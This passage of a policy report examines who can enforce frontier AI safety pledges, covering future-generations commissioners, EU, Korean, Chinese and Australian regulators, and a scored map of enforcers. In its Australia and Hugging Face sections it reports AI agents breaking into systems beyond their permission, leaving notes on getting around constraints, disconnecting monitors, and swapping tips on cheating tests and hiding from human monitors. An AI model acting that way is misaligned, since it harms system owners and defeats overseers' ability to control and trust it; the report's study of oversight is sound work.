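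Howe's best-known dispute was over a planned M4 motorway relief road around Newport, which she opposed. The public inquiry's inspector concluded that the road should go ahead (UK Human Rights Blog, *M4 Newport relief road scrapped*, 2019). In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed a "brave decision". Her influence on the decision is uncertain. Drakeford wrote in his decision letter, quoted in Highways Magazine's *M4 relief road plans dropped*, that the Cabinet rejected the road because of its cost. Later that month, Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe had arranged a meeting with the government because they still disagreed fundamentally about what the Act meant.

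The issue came back on 6 October 2026. That morning Howe's successor, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). In the afternoon a minister announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). Walker's warning did not prevent the study, though the study may not recommend a new road.

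A small budget also limits the office. It receives less than £2 million a year in core public funding, while the AI Security Institute, with £80 million, has more than 40 times as much. At a hearing of the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026), Walker said the office had also raised £2.9 million from other sources over nine years. Much of that comes from organisations that sponsor places on its leadership programme, including the Welsh Government and other public bodies that Walker is supposed to monitor. This is awkward for an independent watchdog, even if the sums are small.

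### Why Israel's commission closed and Hungary's ombudsman shrank

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. An ad hoc parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, a former legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee, and the Speaker appointed him. He could propose bills, according to a commission paper published by the World Future Council (2016). He could also examine any bill and attach an opinion to it, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017).

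Shoham had no formal veto, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion, and a delay near the end of a session can stop a bill from passing. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* cites the World Future Council's view that this amounted to an informal veto.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor. The usual explanation is that members disliked the cost and thought the commission interfered too much in their work. The commission had no way to change this decision, because the members whose bills it could delay also decided whether it survived.

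Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in November 2007 to create the office of Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, and on 26 May 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp to a six-year term, according to the office's *Annual Report 2009*. Slides published by the OECD record three failed votes to choose a commissioner before Fülöp's election. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes the commissioner's powers as strong and very specific. He could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and call on a polluter to stop.

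Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power after the 2010 election with enough seats to write a new constitution. From January 2012, a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced four separate ombudsmen, Fülöp and those for civil rights, minorities and privacy. Converge notes that Fülöp became a deputy with a staff of four, and the Commissioner's *The Role of the Ombudsman* records that he resigned that year because of the changes. The government presented the merger as a simplification, while critics thought the government was removing checks on its power.

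Hungary's constitution weakened the main institution that enforces its commitment to future generations, but it also strengthened that commitment by obliging the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for them.

The promise still had some force. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court relied partly on the duty to protect water for later generations when it struck down a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. Gyula Bándi, then the deputy commissioner for future generations, had objected to the idea, and his objection helped because the country's president, who had more power, shared it and took the law to court.

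Both of the bodies that could obstruct a government lost that power within about five years, while the Finnish and Welsh ones, which rely mostly on persuasion, still exist. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and Hungary's new government was weakening many institutions at once. But the pattern makes sense, because a legislature has much more reason to abolish an official who delays its bills than a committee that writes reports. Putting the office in a constitution would make it harder to remove, unless one party has the votes to rewrite the constitution.

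### Can anyone be a trustee for people who don't exist?

Many philosophers think these bodies correct a fault in democracy. In *Representing future generations* (2010), Dennis Thompson argued that democracies favour the present because only the living take part in them. He proposed that each generation should act as a trustee of the democratic process and leave later citizens in competent control of their collective decisions. *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), edited by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, collects arguments for and against a wide range of designs, including ombudsmen and youth quotas in parliament.

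Sceptics object that a commissioner cannot represent people who do not yet exist. Voters can choose an MP and remove one who ignores them, but unborn people can do neither, and they cannot tell a commissioner who has misjudged what they want. Living people can dismiss the commissioner, which is how Israel's commission ended, but this makes the problem worse because the commissioner is supposed to resist their interests.

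Institutions that represent future generations are only partly comparable to the guardians that societies appoint for small children, although their defenders often make the comparison. A judge can remove a bad guardian, and the child will grow up and may complain. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) unintentionally illustrates the difficulty of speaking for people who can't yet object. It opens with a message that the Commissioner's office wrote in the voice of Ameerah, an invented ten-year-old girl living in Wales in 2050, who praises the office and thanks today's adults for their bold choices.

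Anyone can invent a future person like Ameerah whose interests support their own position. A group that wants to pause AI can argue that future people need protection from a catastrophe, while a developer can argue just as sincerely that those people need the medicines faster AI would bring, and that every year of delay harms them. Dobson's proxy voters would have the same problem, because choosing environmental groups as the electorate means deciding in advance what future people care about.

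Thompson's version avoids much of this because his trustee only has to keep future people able to decide, not guess what they will want. The trustee therefore has a clear reason to oppose a loss of human control over AI, but much less to contribute on questions such as how fast hospitals should adopt AI.

How much the objection matters also depends on the institution's design. An advisory body needs little authority because elected politicians still decide, but a body that can block their decisions needs much more, and neither an election nor a contract with the unborn can supply it. The powers most useful for enforcing a pledge are therefore the hardest to justify.

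### What these bodies have done about AI

These institutions have done very little about the safety of advanced models. Finland's committee has probably considered AI the longest. In 2018 it published a study of 100 radical technologies, including several forms of AI, and in 2021 it questioned an AI language model at one of its meetings. Neither exercise created any obligations. Israel's commission closed long before the first AI summit, and Hungary's deputy commissioner has worked mainly on the environment.

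The Welsh office named AI and digital technology as an area of focus in its strategy for 2023 to 2030, according to Knowledge Hub's *Cymru Can* (2024). But when a Senedd member asked about AI in February 2026, Heledd Morgan, who leads that work, said it had been "a bit of a challenge" because the office had limited capacity. Food, another area of focus, had attracted more enthusiasm from public bodies. Her team had recommended that the Welsh Government set up a dedicated AI resource, and the government has since created an Office for Artificial Intelligence. The team also sits on an advisory group of public sector leaders. All of this work concerns how Welsh public services use AI. Walker's summary of the year, *A year of impact powering change*, does not mention AI.

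Walker's boldest intervention came in November 2026, when he called on Wales to stop approving new AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards were in place (Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). In December the countryside charity CPRW backed him, calling for the pause to last until the centres' combined environmental impact had been assessed (Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Walker can recommend a pause but cannot impose one. A shortage of data centres might slow AI developers down, but it would not make them test their models or keep the commitments they made in Seoul.

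In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. It commits governments to consider later generations in their decisions and, in general terms, to reduce the risks of new technologies. The detailed passages on AI are in another annex, the Global Digital Compact, which called for an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026) reported that the UN had created a Special Envoy for Future Generations, inspired by Wales. Nobody appears to have used the declaration to hold a government or a developer to an AI safety pledge.

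### How one could be used on an AI pledge

The simplest step would be to demand a published account of progress on the Seoul commitments. An MP's question about Google in 2025 did not produce one. A commissioner with Welsh-style powers over the UK government could review how it monitors those commitments and make recommendations that ministers could not simply ignore. In the collection edited by González-Ricoy and Gosseries, Simon Caney suggests that every government publish its long-term plans and defend them in parliament on a fixed day. That debate could cover AI pledges.

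A commissioner could also check whether a budget matches a promise, for example by asking whether an institute has the staff to test every model ministers say it will test. But Walker told the Senedd committee that budgets were perhaps the area that had most frustrated him and his predecessor. Ministers say they apply the Act when they set budgets, but they do not always show how it affected their decisions.

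Going to court would be the strongest option. A law could give the commissioner standing without proof of injury, which would avoid the argument about lost staff time that the American nonprofits face. The commissioner would still need a legal duty to enforce, and a voluntary pledge does not create one. Hungary's judges could protect groundwater because the constitution required them to.

None of the existing bodies is well placed to try this. The UK, rather than Wales, signed the summit pledges, and Walker has no authority over the UK government. The Welsh Act does not cover private companies either, so he could not order Google DeepMind to publish a test result. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has no national body of this kind.

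Future generations may also not be the right group to represent. Many of the AI harms that experts forecast, from cyberattacks to a loss of control, could happen within a decade. At current birth rates, children born over the next ten years will make up only about a tenth of Britain's population in 2036, so about nine in ten victims of a disaster that year would be people who are alive now, most of them old enough to vote. Unlike future generations, these people could press for the pledges themselves, but they don't because each has too little to gain from the effort.

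Human extinction would differ in scale from other harms because it would also prevent every later generation from being born. Philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong people who are never born. An enforcer does not need to settle the question, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. An office with a duty to protect people of any age from severe risks could do the same work on AI pledges as an institution for future generations, without claiming to know what the unborn want.

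## How the available enforcers differ between countries

Anyone trying to enforce a pledge has to identify the enforcers country by country. Wales has a commissioner who can hold ministers to account for how their decisions affect future generations, but the United States has nobody similar. California's attorney general can subpoena OpenAI, while Britain's attorney general mainly advises the government on the law. A campaigner in Beijing could compare a developer's documents, as the Midas Project does, but would struggle to publish an accusation.

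| | Who can demand information from a developer? | Who can impose a penalty? | Can private groups sue or publish freely? | Is a frontier developer based there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress | Mostly courts, when an attorney general or the commission sues | Yes, but plaintiffs usually need an injury of their own | Yes, most of them |
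| United Kingdom | Parliamentary committees, which can do little about a refusal | No AI regulator, but the competition authority can fine companies that mislead consumers | Yes, and groups can often challenge government decisions without an injury of their own | Google DeepMind, which has an American owner |
| European Union | The AI Office | The European Commission, which includes the AI Office | Yes, and anyone can complain to the AI Office | Mistral AI, which trails the leaders |
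| China | The Cyberspace Administration and other state bodies | The same bodies | Only within limits the state sets | Several, including DeepSeek and Zhipu.ai |
| South Korea | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The same ministry | Yes, but plaintiffs usually need an injury of their own | Naver and Samsung signed in Seoul, but their models trail the leaders |

Britain has more information about frontier models than legal power to act on it. Its safety institute tests models with their developers' consent, and the business committee's November report listed the legal powers the institute lacks. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court. But it would have to show that the company made a false claim that could influence what consumers do, and a promise to ministers in Seoul probably doesn't qualify.

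### The European Union

The EU's AI Act turns several of the Seoul promises into legal duties. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A developer from outside the EU has the same duties if it sells the model there.

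These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require corrective measures, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to the market, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

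For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, about the rate OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025, a 3% fine would be $600 million. That is three times each developer's annual compliance cost in the earlier invented example. By contrast, California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their mandatory duties. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), signatories may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other developers must demonstrate equivalent compliance by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

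The Code is also more specific than the Seoul text. It requires a safety framework before a model goes on the market, with risk tiers based on what the model can do. A developer has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An inspector can check whether a developer met these deadlines far more easily than whether it kept a promise to act "as appropriate".

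The AI Office's main enforcement step so far has been to request information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than 30 developers received them. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

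On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not publicly used that power against a frontier developer, so nobody knows how much evidence it would want before doing so.

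The Office still depends heavily on what developers disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. A recall would not have helped, because OpenAI had not put the model on sale. The Office has since opened one complaints channel for the public and another for businesses that build on a developer's model. It therefore no longer has to rely only on its own inspections, though it still decides which complaints to pursue.

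The European Commission can act without developers' permission, but it has to consider how the US government might respond. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, so a large fine for OpenAI could lead to a trade dispute.

### South Korea

South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit and now has a law, the AI Basic Act, that covers some of the same issues. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet other criteria set by the Ministry of Science and ICT. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. A large foreign developer without a Korean office must appoint a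 local representative.

The threshold may exclude most developers, since LawAI could identify only two that had reached the same one in California.

In South Korea, the ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which OpenAI earns in about half a minute. The ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. It can therefore ask a large developer about its safety tests, but the developer would lose almost nothing by refusing to improve them.

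Korean lawyers have found other gaps. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported that critics at a Seoul event in November said the law doesn't make clear who has which duties. It also lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

The Korean government has a reason to enforce leniently, because it is trying to build up domestic developers. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the president's AI strategy council, wants the country to keep developing its own models. He cited the US export controls placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June and warned that such controls could return at any time. A government that fears losing access to American models may hesitate to penalise the companies that make them or the domestic firms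 that might replace them.

Naver published a safety framework after signing in Seoul. According to METR, Samsung had not published one by December 2025. Korean journalists and campaign groups can ask why without a new law.

### China

China's regulators can act before a model reaches the public. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration and six other state bodies issued in 2023 require a company to register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. Officials can order a company to correct a violation or suspend the service. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the police also have powers over technology companies.

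Zhang and colleagues note that these assessments mainly cover content and security, not catastrophic risk. To pass, a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a dangerous internal model could go unassessed.

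None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai) had published a safety framework by December 2025. They may have tested their models privately, but they had also promised to publish a framework, and no Chinese authority appears to have pursued them for failing to do so. China's government did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, so it had made no pledge of its own at Seoul to enforce.

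Chinese developers have made other promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. The original signatories promised safety assessments before release and continuous testing afterwards. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. The state may know whether the signatories are keeping these promises, but the public has little information to judge by.

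Private groups in China cannot fill this gap as they might in California. The Communist Party supervises the courts and the press, and most campaign groups need an official sponsor to register. A journalist who accused a favoured developer of hiding dangerous test results could have the article censored. Chinese companies can still face legal pressure. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI company liable for generating images of the Japanese character Ultraman without permission, and state prosecutors can sue over some harms to the public, such as misuse of personal data. But these cases rest on laws the state has already made, and an outsider who wanted to enforce an international pledge against the government's wishes would have no independent institution to turn to.

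### Is a regulator that can stop a release enough?

One could argue from the same facts that China has the better system, because an official who can refuse to approve a model doesn't need to wait for an injury, win an election or spend six years in court. Delay is also expensive for developers. If a new model would add a fifth to a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion, each month's delay would cost about $333 million, and a two-month delay would cost more than the EU's maximum fine. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to use their existing system to require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain safety frameworks.

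The argument is right that the power to stop releases gives officials influence over developers. American nuclear operators, for instance, took their own inspectors much more seriously after the federal regulator had shut down the Peach Bottom plant. But that power enforces a safety pledge only if the officials who hold it want the pledge kept. A government in a commercial or military race may approve a dangerous model because a rival country has one. China's regulators have so far used their power mainly to control what models say. In September 2026, the White House used its influence over developers to keep new models away from British testers.

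People also need to be able to challenge a regulator's bad decisions. The EU now has a power of recall, independent courts, a free press and a public complaints channel. On paper, that is a stronger combination than China's, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will use its recall power.

### Countries that host no frontier developer

Most of the governments that signed the summit declarations have no domestic frontier developer to regulate. They can still set conditions for selling in their market, write safety requirements into their contracts for buying AI, or put diplomatic pressure on the countries where frontier developers are based. Australia has been learning how much these methods can achieve.

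Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

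Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct how the government learned of the breach. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not find out about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The documents are public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and a minister tabled them in parliament.

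OpenAI knew about a breach for at least 29 days before reporting it. The Seoul commitments contain no promise to report incidents, so Australia could not accuse the company of breaking one. It was also unclear whether the agent's intrusion had broken Australian law. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator whose standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluations and report incidents quickly (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The first two requirements would make promises like those made in Seoul enforceable in Australia, and the reporting requirement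 would be new.

The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One asks agencies to consider criminal law reform, including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). None of this is law yet. The government had already planned AI legislation for early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, so the breach probably toughened an existing plan.

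Australia has another form of market power, because AI developers want to build data centres there. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in planned data centres in Sydney and Queensland that still needed official approval. A state legislator, Abigail Boyd, wanted planners to consider the social harm the technology causes. Refusing approval would be costly for both Australia and the developers, since economists expect the country's data centre construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030.

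Diplomacy has produced less. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman and used the breach to argue for global safeguards. But the US government has the most power over OpenAI, and Australia had already angered it by banning under-16s from social media. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator, thinks Australia could lead other countries in a campaign for better safeguards. A small market's main weakness is that a developer can leave it without losing much. If the campaign led several countries to adopt the same testing rules, developers would find it harder to leave them all.

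Market access has another limit as an enforcement tool, and involving more countries would not remove it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale in Australia, so no condition of sale could have kept it out. The new regulator could punish OpenAI through the products the company does sell there, but only after someone had discovered the breach, and in this case OpenAI discovered it itself.

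## Combining the enforcers into one map and checking it

A map of enforcers lists every actor that might enforce a pledge, with a score for each on the four tests: information, motive, lever and independence. Each map covers only one pledge, because an actor that can enforce one pledge well may be useless for another.

The table covers two of the Seoul promises: to publish a safety framework, and to hold back any model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own threshold.

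An actor scores 0 if it fails a test, 1 if it partly passes and 2 if it passes. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for publishing a framework and the second is for holding back a dangerous model. The last two columns show the product of the four scores, so the maximum is 16. Every score is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections, and is for a country where the actor is at its strongest.

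| Enforcer | Information | Motive | Lever | Independence | Publish | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | 2 / 1: they test some models, if developers agree | 1: their job is to study risks, not to police promises | 1: they can publish findings but not fine anyone | 1: they need developers' cooperation and ministers' money | 2 | 1 |
| Legislators | 2 / 0: they rely on witnesses to learn what happens inside a company | 1: voters favour regulation, but few may vote on it | 2 / 1: three US states require frameworks, but none requires a promise to stop | 1: AI companies and their investors fund campaigns | 4 | 0 |
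| State attorneys general | 2 / 1: they can issue subpoenas, but usually after an incident | 1: they prefer cases with visible victims | 2 / 1: they can sue over a missing framework, but a company may delete its promise to stop | 2: they need nothing from developers | 8 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 2 / 1: it can demand documents, but depends on what developers disclose | 2: enforcing the AI Act is its job | 2 / 1: it can seek fines and recalls, but a recall cannot reach a model kept in-house | 1: Washington has threatened tariffs | 8 | 2 |
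| Employees | 2: they run the tests | 1: many care about safety but also own shares | 1: they can report or resign, but the law protects few of them | 1: they risk their pay and visas | 2 | 2 |
| Insurers | 2 / 0: they rarely inspect frontier developers | 0: many exclude AI losses | 1: large developers can pay many claims themselves | 2: they can turn a customer away | 0 | 0 |
| Shareholders | 2 / 0: they see what the company discloses | 1: skipping a test may raise the share price | 0 / 1: they can sue over a false statement, but not a missing document | 1: exposing a breach can cost them money | 0 | 0 |
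| Rival developers | 2 / 1: they can test each other's released models | 1: they may prefer to copy the breach | 1: they can criticise, or sue over false advertising | 1: joint testing needs the other company's consent | 2 | 1 |
| Watchdogs and journalists | 2 / 1: they can compare documents, but need insiders for the rest | 2: exposing breaches is their work | 1: they rely mostly on publicity | 1: watchdogs have few donors, and OpenAI has subpoenaed several | 4 | 2 |
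| Bodies for future generations | 2 / 0: they have no access to developers | 1: they have a duty to later generations but have done little on AI | 0: none has authority over a frontier developer | 1: legislatures can abolish them | 0 | 0 |

The products only rank the actors, so a score of 8 does not mean an actor is four times as likely to act as one with a score of 2.

Attorneys general and the AI Office rank first as enforcers of the commitment to publish a framework, but they got the necessary powers only in 2026. Eight Seoul signatories still had no framework in December 2025, and we don't yet know whether either enforcer will pursue a company for failing to publish one.

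No actor scores above 2 on holding back a dangerous model. Raising any one score by a point would still leave every actor at 4 or below, so the weak result does not depend on a single disputed judgement.

### Why the scores multiply

An actor's scores multiply because enforcement requires all four things at once. An attorney general who has never heard of a breach will not sue over it, however strong the law is. If the scores were added, insurers would get 5 out of 8 on publishing a framework, the same as employees, even though an insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to act.

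Actors can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a tester at a large developer in California finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold in the company's framework, and that colleagues are using it without the promised safeguards. A case could develop in four steps:

1. The tester has the evidence but cannot penalise her employer, so she talks to a journalist.
2. The journalist, or a watchdog, compares her account with the framework in force at the time and publishes a specific accusation.
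3. A legislator puts the accusation to the company at a hearing, and the company gives an answer on the record.
4. The attorney general demands the test results. If the company ignored its framework or gave a false answer about a catastrophic risk, the state can sue under SB 53.

The more people who have to act, the less likely a case is to reach court. If each of the four people has a 60% chance of doing their part, the case reaches court only 13% of the time. If the tester goes straight to the attorney general, only two people have to act, and the chance is 36%. SB 53 protects her for doing this if she works in a safety role. But the direct route brings no publicity, and an attorney general with a small staff may find a private report easier to ignore than a public scandal.

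In 2026 the route from insiders to attorneys general was quicker than the full chain. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who described warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had left notes on how to get around OpenAI's constraints, and in earlier tests monitoring systems had been disconnected. Ten days after the story first appeared, 15 attorneys general quoted these details in a letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told the company to preserve the notes and not to punish whistleblowers. Alabama, one of the 15 states, then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

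Campaigners also go directly to attorneys general. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups sceptical of AI, has asked California's attorney general several times to investigate OpenAI, according to Russell in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

### When every enforcer depends on the same disclosure

A long list of enforcers can look more reassuring than it should. Suppose five enforcers each have a 20% chance of acting on a breach. If they act independently, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of them acts and a 67% chance that at least one does.

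Now suppose that nobody can act until someone discloses the breach, which happens 30% of the time, and that each enforcer then has a two-thirds chance of acting. Each one's overall chance is still 20%. But the chance that at least one acts is:

0.3 × (1 − (1/3)⁵) ≈ **30%**

Doubling the number of enforcers to ten would raise the first figure from 67% to 89% but leave the second at 30%. Adding an independent source of disclosure, just as likely as the existing one, would raise the second figure to 51%. A funder may therefore do more good by protecting whistleblowers or paying for inspections than by supporting another group that reacts to the news.

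OpenAI drew a similar lesson about computer security from the attack. Its technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, because agents may find a flaw in any single control.

Outside reviewers are not an independent source if the company decides what they see. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its models had behaved. Their analysis covered 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says the period began on 26 June, which would still leave out the first warnings in May. It also reports that the researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said such groups' access is "entirely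 at OpenAI's discretion" (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

### Who responded to the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available check on the map, because so many potential enforcers knew about it. The table's early dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The later dates also draw on ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), and a press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026).

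| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or did | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None used |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop | None used |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | Publicity and a report to law enforcement |
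| 20–21 July | OpenAI | Connected the attack to its own agents, blocked the test and told the public | Control of its own systems |
| 24 July | Reuters | Reported insiders' accounts of earlier warning signs | Publicity |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped training and running the main model involved | Control of its own systems |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve records and stop such tests | Threat of legal action |
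| 10 August | A California legislative committee | Heard that SB 53 had not required a report | Public hearing |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Announced a subpoena | State consumer protection law |
| Early September | California's attorney general | Announced a formal investigation | Power to investigate under state law |
| 4 September | Chair of a House of Commons committee | Asked a minister whether voluntary commitments were sufficient | Public letter |
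| 9–10 September | Three US senators | Demanded information, and one of them, Josh Hawley, opened an investigation | Letters |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit | Sued to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems | California's computer-access law |
| 30 September | Hawley's Senate subcommittee | Held a hearing, which Sam Altman declined to attend | Public hearing |
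| 30 September | California's attorney general | Served a subpoena | State law |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Sued OpenAI and four other developers, citing the attack | California's Unfair Competition Law |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |

Four months passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and California's lawsuit. Consistent with the scores, attorneys general had the strongest powers and used them. Insurers, shareholders and bodies for future generations appear to have taken no action against OpenAI.

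### What the map would have got wrong

The map has no row for the victim, yet Hugging Face found the attack, stopped it and made it public. It was much less interested in punishing OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A map of who could enforce a cybersecurity pledge should therefore include likely victims, scoring them high on information and lower on motive.

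The map also gives employees the top score for information. Staff had seen warning signs since May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. Sources told Reuters that the company's tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. For an incident like this one, a score of 1 would be more accurate.

Anyone who based the attorney general's score on SB 53 would have correctly expected the attorney general to act, but California sued under older, more general laws instead.

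The expected order was also wrong, because the 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI five weeks before the senators did. A score of 1 for motive was probably too low, because the case had an obvious victim, which gave officials in many states a reason to act.

None of this proves that anyone would enforce a Seoul commitment. California's case rests on state law, not an international pledge. The trigger was a visible attack on a company that could describe what had happened. If OpenAI had broken its promise to hold back a dangerous model and nobody had been attacked, there might have been no disclosure to prompt the other responses.

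A less visible OpenAI incident the same year supports that interpretation. For roughly two months, agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June but made no public disclosure like Hugging Face's.

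OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed them to do so. Two members of Congress had already asked the company about incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer.

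The European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The AI Office may have known before the public did. In that case, the EU's reporting duty provided a second source of disclosure. If the report arrived after the Reuters story, it added much less.

### Common mistakes in mapping enforcers

Four mistakes make a map look stronger than it is:

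- Counting actors who only comment. The sign is a "lever" column full of letters and speeches. Altman declined to attend Hawley's hearing and faced no immediate penalty. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reports, but their employers could ignore it unless the signatories were also prepared to stop work. A useful check is to ask what the company would lose by ignoring the actor.
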